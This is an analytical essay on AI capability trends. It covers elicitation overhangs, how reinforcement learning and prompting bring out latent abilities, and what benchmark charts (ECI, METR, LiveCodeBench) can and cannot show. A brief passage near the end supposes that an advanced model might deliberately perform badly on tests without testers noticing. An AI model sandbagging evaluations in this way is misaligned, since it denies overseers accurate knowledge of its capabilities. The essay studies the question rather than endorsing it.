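*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making individual steps more reliable can create new abilities. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution once in about 70,000 attempts:

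0.8^50 ≈ 0.000014

If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Before training, it could already do every step, but it would almost never have produced the full solution, even in 256 attempts. Both sides can therefore be right. They would find elicitation on short problems, where the base model succeeds fairly often, and new abilities on long ones.

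Experiments on combining skills give some support to this when models have already learned the component skills well. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first taught models either the component skills of a task or only the combined task, then applied reinforcement learning. In models that had learned the components well, reinforcement learning produced an advantage that persisted even when the version without it had 512 attempts. In the other models, the version without reinforcement learning caught up within 32 attempts.

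*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models chain together several small algebra problems only if their earlier training included some chained problems, not just the components. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with earlier results. Both findings come from artificial tasks, so neither necessarily applies to large commercial models.

Models can also learn to solve some problems that they never solve at first, although the formal argument suggests otherwise. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned such problems because the reward gave credit for partial progress. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) examines using a curriculum instead. The proof still holds for a reward that checks only the final answer, but developers can use other rewards.

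Longer training also seems to improve reasoning itself. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a modest gain after sustained training, on top of a larger effect on formatting. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Companies now train at a far larger scale than these academic experiments did, so the published results may understate what reinforcement learning adds.

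Some of the evidence for new abilities is weaker than it sounds. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that reinforcement learning appears to have built from scratch. But one of them responds to the standard wording of a final answer and another to the phrase "we can write", so these two could easily be habits of presentation.

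### A test without scaffolds

Better scaffolds could also have caused part of the speed-up, at least on METR's measure, because testers usually run new models in new scaffolds. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a change that scaffolds could not explain. They asked whether models released since September 2024 were better at hard problems than their results on easier ones would predict.

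They began with METR's tasks, grouped by how long the tasks take a human. The figures are changes in success rate, in percentage points a year:

| Human working time | Before September 2024 | After | After, predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | About 0 | 2 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

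Progress seems to have moved from short tasks to long ones. The last column uses the simplest form of item response theory, which gives each model one ability and each task one difficulty. It shows that most of this shift would have happened anyway, because success rates change little on tasks that models nearly always fail or nearly always pass. As ability rises, the fastest progress therefore moves to harder tasks.

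Only the longest tasks improved noticeably faster than predicted, and METR's data can't show whether the models or the scaffolds were responsible. When Meng and colleagues looked for a single scaffold that testers had used both before and after September 2024, they found only one newer model tested with it on the longest tasks, and it wasn't a reasoning model.

They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming contest problems that people had already labelled easy, medium or hard. The model reads each problem and writes a program, without tools or a scaffold. The data cover 66 models, 14 of them from before September 2024.

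Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability, θ, from the easy and medium problems alone. They then fitted this equation to the hard ones:

log-odds of success = αθ + c + δN

Here c depends on the problem, and N is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. δ is how much more newer models succeed on hard problems than their ability predicts. α is how sharply hard problems separate strong models from weak ones, compared with easier problems. The researchers couldn't reliably estimate both α and δ from the data, because a larger α would also favour the newer models, which are mostly stronger. They therefore fixed α at several values and reported δ for each.

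With α at 1, which they consider conservative, δ was 0.40, enough to raise a success rate on hard problems from 18% to about 25%. With α at 0.83, their best estimate, δ was 0.74. The effect would disappear only if α were about 1.22.

The result depends a good deal on OpenAI's models. Excluding them lowered the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias, and the researchers can't rule out that a new family of models would show no effect. The effect also grew over time instead of appearing at a single date.

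The older models solved 3.8% of hard problems on one attempt and only 7.0% within ten, while newer models solved 27.6% on one. If the older models' failures had been mostly bad luck, ten attempts should have raised their score to nearly 20%, but they tended to fail the same problems every time. This counts against the idea that training merely made existing successes more frequent, though in Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed far more than ten attempts to catch up.

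Meng and colleagues do not claim that reasoning training caused the gain. The newer models also had more training overall and used more computing power per answer. Among models released since September 2024, reasoning models had a further advantage of about 0.29 on hard problems, but the same comparison in an earlier, less complete set of models showed a slight disadvantage.

The LiveCodeBench result shows that the models changed in a way that better scaffolds can't explain, at least in contest programming. But δ doesn't measure a speed-up, because models could become relatively better at hard problems while overall progress stayed steady.

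### Could the index itself have changed?

The ECI may measure something different at the top of its range than at the bottom. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, points out that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at these tasks. If an index adds tests that suit the newest models, scores will rise faster even if overall ability grows at the same rate as before.

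The ECI models a benchmark score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have values of α about 1.5 times as high on average. The formula should allow for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. Lewis sees little reason to expect that of tests as different as chess puzzles and long programming tasks.

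METR's time horizon may have a similar fault. Its tasks come from several sets, including a large one of very short actions and another of longer projects. Lewis finds that progress speeds up when models have solved about a quarter of all the tasks, which is roughly when they have solved all the short ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster from that point on. The ECI and METR's measure would then be distorted in the same way, and their agreement about 2024 would be much weaker evidence.

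Lewis describes this account as far from conclusive. Both it and Epoch AI's explanation that developers didn't train for those conditions fit the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML, which is a single benchmark. The LiveCodeBench result supports one part of Lewis's argument, because it suggests that newer models have a different mix of strengths, which no single number can fully describe. The comparison between V3 and R1 is also open to the objection, since an index that favours reasoning would exaggerate R1's lead.

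A useful test would be to recalculate each model's ECI using only benchmarks older than that model. If the speed-up remained, new benchmarks could not have caused it. Epoch AI's published analyses don't include this test.

### How much can be assigned to each cause?

Better scaffolds probably account for little of the speed-up. METR found no significant difference when it compared several good scaffolds, and newer models scored higher than older ones on LiveCodeBench without any scaffold.

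Reasoning training, together with the longer answers it produces, can account for the jump of about 5 ECI points in September 2024. The best evidence is the difference of nearly 7 points between V3 and R1. Part of the September jump was elicitation in the ordinary sense, because a better prompt could have produced some of the same gain in older models. The medical exam results suggest that this part may be large in some subjects, but nobody has measured it across the benchmarks in the ECI.

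The steeper trend since then accounts for about three quarters of the lead by June 2026, but the published data aren't enough to separate the effect of better models from that of better elicitation. More reinforcement learning, better base models, more computing power per answer and changes in the benchmarks could all have contributed. A simple elicitation overhang is an unlikely explanation, since closing it would raise scores only once, and the faster trend lasted for at least 21 months. However, developers could have closed a large gap slowly. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' success rate on one attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts, which leaves plenty of room for training to keep bringing out abilities the base model already had.

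An experiment with old open models could help answer this question. Llama 2, for example, came out in July 2023, and anyone with a copy of its weights can still train it. If modern reasoning training improved Llama 2 as much as it improved DeepSeek's base model, then much of the ability behind the 2024 speed-up was probably already present in 2023. If the training helped Llama 2 only a little, the base models must have improved first. Llama 2 was well behind the best models of its time, though, so a small gain would be weaker evidence about GPT-4.

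## Does an elicitation overhang make progress look smoother or more abrupt?

An elicitation overhang can make progress look smoother or more abrupt, depending on when training adds abilities and when people learn to use them. If training adds many abilities at once but people learn to use them one by one, measured progress looks gradual despite the jump in training. Measured progress jumps when one new method brings out many abilities together, even if training added them steadily.

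### Latent capability minus the gap

Rearranging the definition of the elicitation gap gives

measured capability = latent capability − elicitation gap

and over any period

measured growth = latent growth − growth of the gap

If the gap between measured and latent capability stays the same size, the chart of measured capability is too low but has the right shape. If the gap grows, measured capability rises more slowly than latent capability, and if the gap shrinks, measured capability rises faster.

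Suppose latent capability normally grows by 10 points a year on an index with no maximum. In year 0, a new kind of training adds another 20 points at once, but nobody knows how to use them yet. Users then work it out at a steady rate over four years:

| Hidden step | Latent capability | Elicitation gap | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, before the new training | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Year 0, after the new training | 40 | 20 | 20 |
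| Year 1 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Year 4 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Year 5 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Latent capability jumps by the equivalent of two years of ordinary progress, but the chart rises by 15 points a year for four years and then returns to 10. An analyst would see two trend breaks and no discontinuity. They might well look for something that slowed training in year 4, even though the chart's growth slowed only because users had no hidden ability left to discover.

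Now suppose latent capability grows smoothly, with a constant gap of 15 points. In year 3, someone finds a method that closes the gap for every model:

| Late method | Latent capability | Elicitation gap | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Year 3, before the method | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Year 3, after the method | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Year 4 | 65 | 0 | 65 |

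The chart shows a jump of 15 points, worth 1.5 years of progress, although training never changed pace.

By AI Impacts' standard, even a moderate discontinuity must equal at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, so a method would have to add 100 points here to qualify. The 30-point method in the earlier toy chart counted as 15 years of progress only because scores had been rising by 2 points a year. New methods are therefore most likely to count as discontinuities on benchmarks where models had seemed stuck, as they had on multi-step arithmetic before 2022.

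### Gaps that change as models improve

In practice, elicitation gaps are seldom constant. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one of several paraphrases. The difference is largest for models of middling ability.

An elicitation overhang can make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose three successive models have latent scores of 30, 50 and 70, and their measured scores fall short by 5, 20 and 5 points. Their measured scores would be 25, 30 and 65. The latent score rises by 20 points each time, while the measured score rises by 5 and then by 35.

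However, luck alone could produce much of this pattern. A model with an independent 50% chance of answering each wording correctly will get about 97% of questions right on at least one of five wordings, 47 points above its expected score on a single wording. The gap is about 18 points if the chance is 5%, and 5 points if it is 95%. So a wide gap in the middle of the range doesn't show that middling models know much more than their scores suggest.

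The gap between measured and latent capability can also grow with model size. According to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), standard prompts hide the abilities of large models on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and asking for brief answers puts the large models back ahead of smaller ones. Scores on those problems alone could fall while latent capability rose. The effect on an overall score is small, because correcting all of those answers would add only 7.7 points.

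### Many small methods or a few large ones

Most technologies improve through many small inventions. A version that lacks a few of them usually still works fairly well, so progress tends to be gradual. Elicitation may improve the same way.

Suppose people find new methods at random times over four years, and the methods together add 30 points. If there are 60 methods worth half a point each, scores will rise by about 7.5 points in a typical year, give or take 2. If there are two methods worth 15 points each, scores won't rise in most years, but they will jump in a year when someone finds one of the methods.

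Step-by-step prompting was a large discovery, since the written steps alone added 36 points to the original GPT-3's score on MultiArith. The differences between well-made scaffolds seem smaller. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that earlier tests of these two products had also suggested they were probably no better than METR's own scaffolds.

Even a large gain can arrive in stages. GPT-4's base model scored 5% on METR's agent tasks, and a later version reached 38% in METR's best scaffold. One of the versions in between, the first that OpenAI released to the public, completed 20%, according to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness*. Progress would look more gradual on a chart of every version than on a chart of only the first and last.

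How well small gains add up is unclear. If two prompts both get a model to write out its steps, using them together probably helps little more than using one. Eli and Joel, writing for the AI risk assessment organisation SaferAI, extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how quickly such improvements accumulate on a fixed base model. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that forecasting the rate would take new experiments, including some on how well different methods combine.

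An index that combines many benchmarks will also usually look smoother than the separate benchmark charts, unless a method helps on nearly all of them. For example, a method that adds 15 points on one benchmark and nothing on nine others raises the average of all ten by only 1.5 points.

### How quickly people adopt a method

Record benchmark scores can jump as soon as one team publishes a result with a new prompting method, but the benefit to ordinary users may come much later and grow slowly. Step-by-step prompting, for example, took about three years to spread from hobbyists to routine training.

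Slow adoption can also lead to a jump later. Situational Awareness predicts a "sonic boom" in the economic value of AI. Companies need years to change their workflows and build new software before they can use an imperfect AI system. If a later system could join a company as a remote worker, companies could skip most of that effort, and the value they get from AI would rise sharply.

In the model, the gap between AI's potential value to companies and the value they get from it would grow for years and then close. Suppose the potential value is 20, 30, 40 and 50 in four successive years. In the first three years, companies get 15, 18 and 21 because they adapt slowly. In the fourth, a system arrives that needs almost no adaptation, and they get close to 50. The value they get rises by almost 29 points in a year when potential value rises by 10.

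This assumes that companies would adopt such a worker almost at once. They would still have to decide what to delegate, how to check the work and who is responsible for mistakes. Those decisions would take time and spread out the jump, though perhaps not by much if competitors were moving quickly.

### Methods that work only above a threshold

Latent capability itself can jump when a method helps only models above a certain level, because latent capability depends on the best method a model can use. Until someone finds that method, the jump widens the gap between latent and measured capability but doesn't show up in measurements.

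Wei and colleagues' tests of LaMDA show how an elicitation overhang could make progress look more abrupt. On MultiArith, all five sizes of the model scored below 10% with ordinary examples in the prompt, and adding written reasoning steps to those examples helped only the two largest. If Google had released the five models a year apart, smallest first, the record score would have stayed nearly flat until someone tried written steps. If that happened after the last release, the record would have jumped to 44.9%, at least a year after the release of the fourth model, which was already large enough to benefit from them.

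This kind of overhang hides a real jump in capability when it happens, then makes a jump appear at a later date. Re-testing all five models with the new prompting method would date the jump correctly.

### Methods that developers build in before release

Developers now train many prompting methods into their models, so part of the gap closes before outsiders can measure it. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), which tested successive model versions on short programming tasks, suggests that step-by-step prompts can become redundant for advanced models because training has already given them much of the benefit.

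The gain from a built-in method appears on the chart when the new model comes out. If developers release a model every two years, with two years of accumulated methods built into it, the chart will have large steps. More frequent updates make the steps smaller. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times, and its score on the MATH competition problems rose from about 50% to 72%. Situational Awareness reports that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman attributed the improvement to post-training that unlocked latent ability.

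Building a method into models can also turn a possible jump into faster but gradual progress. In 2024, Situational Awareness described a large overhang in how much computing power models could use on each answer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which the essay compares to a person thinking for a few minutes. In experiments with the board game Hex, using about 16 times more computing power during play had made up for 10 times less training. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times more computing power per answer would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more training compute, or about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The essay suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to achieve this gain.

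OpenAI released its first reasoning models a few months later. The ECI jumped by less than 5 points and then rose faster than before for at least 21 months. Developers made reasoning longer and better over several generations of models, so this overhang seems to have closed gradually, if it was as large as the essay suggested.

### Did later training bring out more from the same compute?

If developers had been steadily closing a large gap in every subject, the best scores at a given level of pre-training compute (the compute used in the main training run) should have risen over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for this rise among thousands of post-trained open models.

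For each of six benchmarks, one study plotted scores against pre-training compute and fitted a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models from one period. It then checked what share of the next period's models fell below that curve. On four benchmarks, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%, so the best attainable scores for a given amount of compute had hardly moved. On the hardest MATH problems, more of the later models beat the old curve. In tests of newer models, released up to March 2026, the gains in mathematics were mostly among those with a lot of pre-training compute.

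The gap between base and post-trained models also varied by subject. On a hard test of knowledge, base models already scored close to the best post-trained models with the same compute, but they scored far lower on mathematics and on following instructions. Post-training therefore had much more to add in those two areas, and the later gains appeared in mathematics.

The flat results are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhang and colleagues followed the procedure of a public leaderboard, which scores those four benchmarks by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model never writes out any reasoning. A fixed procedure also can't show gains from new prompts or scaffolds. The results can therefore rule out a large overhang in the four subjects only if it is the kind that training alone would have closed under this test.

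### Is there an overhang now, and is it growing?

People have long suspected that new models have many unused abilities. In March 2023, Willison (2023) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang". Clark thought that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew how much the model could do.

In *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, a LessWrong post written after GPT-5's release, Gabriel Alfour argues more broadly that companies race to train new models before anyone has found out what the current ones can do. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities people have since found in it, and far more research goes into improving the newest models than into studying old ones such as GPT-3 or Llama 2. Safety policies often require extra precautions when a model passes a certain test, but those precautions may come too late if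 models have large unused abilities.

This is a good argument that a gap exists but a weaker one that the gap is growing, and only a change in the gap would affect a chart's slope. Replacing models quickly might leave each new one less explored than the last, but people also apply what they learned from earlier models.

In the leading reply, another forum user guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Large-scale reinforcement learning should bring out a model's abilities reasonably well, at least on the kinds of task it covers and with the same amount of compute per answer as in training. If the guess is right, measured capability has grown at least as fast as latent capability since GPT-4.

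The reply allowed for two remaining gaps. One is in messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check and therefore hard to reward in training. The commenter suggested putting an upper bound on this gap by assuming that, with better elicitation, models could do as well on messy tasks as on the tasks they were trained on. That bound could be very loose. If a model succeeds at 80% of its training tasks and 20% of messy ones, the bound is 60 percentage points, even if the true gap is only 5.

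The other gap is in computing power. Spending far more on computing for each answer, perhaps as much as human wages or more, might give people abilities they would otherwise get 6 to 12 months later. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is 7 to 14 points, more than the jump in September 2024. But few people would pay that much for work a cheaper model could do within a year, so the gain would probably appear in a few expensive demonstrations. Another commenter objected that the estimate was overconfident, because companies could gain a lot from spending more even if their current spending is sensible.

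Alfour said the overhang had grown in some respects, because companies put most of their money and research into scaling, and shrunk in others, because people find the easiest methods first. His main point was that people consistently underestimate it. The two sides therefore disagreed more about the size of the overhang than about whether it was growing, and neither had measured it.

They also disagreed about scaffolds. Alfour argued that products such as Claude Code do much better at programming mainly because of their scaffolding, and that METR's experiments are a poor guide because METR doesn't build such products for a living. METR has since answered part of this objection by testing Claude Code itself, which did no better than METR's scaffold on the same model. But Li and colleagues found large differences between scaffolds on tasks of up to eight hours, so the question remains open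 for very long tasks.

### Can anyone name a task that models could do but don't?

One sceptic asked for an example of something useful that current models could do in theory but that nobody had got them to do, leaving aside enormous spending on computing power. Alfour replied with a list of methods rather than the concrete task the sceptic wanted: "Better prompt engineering, fine-tuning, interpretability, scaffolding, sampling." Alfour then argued that people will know much more about using these models in three years, so being unable to think of examples today isn't informative.

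The sceptic wasn't persuaded. In their experience, models fail at tasks such as fixing difficult bugs because they reason poorly, and better prompts don't correct that. Many elicitation methods also need a person to write detailed instructions for a particular task, so some of the ability comes from the person.

Alfour is right that nobody can list methods they haven't thought of. But if a lack of examples never counts against an overhang, it is hard to say what evidence would. The GPT-3 example supports both sides. In June 2020, hardly anyone could have named multi-step arithmetic as a hidden ability, yet hobbyists found it within weeks of getting access. If today's models had an equally large and simple hidden ability, many more people would be looking for it.

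Other commenters did suggest candidates. In an Anthropic experiment, a Claude model ran a small shop and made many odd mistakes. The company thought better tools and more careful prompts would probably fix a lot of them. Developers have put far less work into shopkeeping than into programming, which earns them more money. If the overhang is mostly in neglected tasks like this, developers will probably close it one task at a time, and progress on a broad index will look smooth.

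A more testable version of the question, also from the thread, is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's best if given as much elicitation as possible. The evidence is mixed. A better prompt closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on a medical exam, but older models remained far behind newer ones on hard programming problems, even with ten attempts at each.

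The gap between measured and latent capability could grow regardless of how much effort people put into elicitation, because current methods might stop working on sufficiently advanced models. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on tests. This could happen gradually, and testers might not notice. Scores would then rise more slowly than latent capability, and could jump if the model stopped holding back. Nobody knows how likely this is, and nobody could predict it from a chart of scores.

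### What would a pause in training reveal?

If training stopped, latent capability would stay fixed, and scores could rise further only if the gap shrank. In the hidden-step example, a pause at year 1 would hold latent capability at 50. Scores would then rise from 35 to 50 over three years, at 5 points a year instead of 15. In the late-method example, the same pause would leave scores flat for two years, and then they would jump 15 points without any new model.

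A pause would probably also lead people to close the gap faster. Companies currently gain more from training a new model than from exploring an old one. If they couldn't train new models, they would have a reason to move staff and money to the old ones. Chipmakers did something similar in the 2000s, when they could no longer make single processor cores much faster and began putting several on each chip. Fast progress during a pause would therefore be good evidence that an overhang existed, but it would exaggerate how much elicitation had contributed to progress before the pause.

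The result would depend on what the pause prohibited. If companies could still post-train existing base models with reinforcement learning, scores might rise a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether the speed-up of 2024 counts as closing an overhang, and the same question would apply to these gains.

People who debate pauses more often worry about a *hardware overhang*, in which chips keep improving during the pause and developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for precedents and finds none. That is some evidence against a sudden catch-up, but it concerns unused hardware, not unused abilities in existing models.

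AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, a company catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and depends partly on how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, computing power was the main limit and a company could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, developers needed what they learned in the years between.

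An elicitation overhang would raise the scores of existing models during the pause, while a hardware overhang would raise the scores of new models after it. Testers could therefore tell the two apart if they kept measuring the old models throughout the pause.

Open models already provide a small version of this experiment, because anyone with a copy can keep looking for better ways to use the same weights. Someone who steals a company's model can do the same. Eli and Joel argue that risk assessments should therefore allow for improvements made after a model is released or stolen. But most people lose interest in an old model once a better one is available, so a lack of late discoveries may only show that few people were looking.

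### What can a forecaster infer from the shape of a chart?

We can't be sure whether latent capability grew smoothly just from seeing a smooth curve or a jump in a chart of scores. A forecaster who ignores this can make large errors even when the scores are accurate.

In the hidden-step example, someone in year 3 who expects 15 points a year to continue will predict a score of 110 in year 6. The actual score will be 100, because the gap closes in year 4. In the late-method example, the score rises by 25 points between year 2 and year 3. Someone who takes that as the new pace will predict 80 for year 4, but the actual score will be 65.

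An overhang can also delay a warning. Suppose a company plans to take extra precautions when a model scores 40. In the hidden-step example, latent capability reaches 40 in year 0, but the measured score takes about 16 months longer (20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.3 years) to get there. During that time, an attacker who found the right methods early could get dangerous performance from a model that still scores below the threshold on the company's own tests.

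The same arithmetic limits how much an overhang can explain. In June 2026, reasoning models were about 18 ECI points above the older trend. If latent capability had kept rising at the older trend's rate, the gap between latent and measured capability must have shrunk by 18 points since September 2024, so it was at least that large then. The best model without reasoning training scored about 133 in September 2024, so its latent capability would have been 151 or more, above GPT-5's score of 150.

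Elicitation seems unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, at least for programming. If it did, better methods could have made a model from September 2024 as capable as GPT-5, but the older models in Meng and colleagues' data stayed far behind even with ten attempts at each hard problem.
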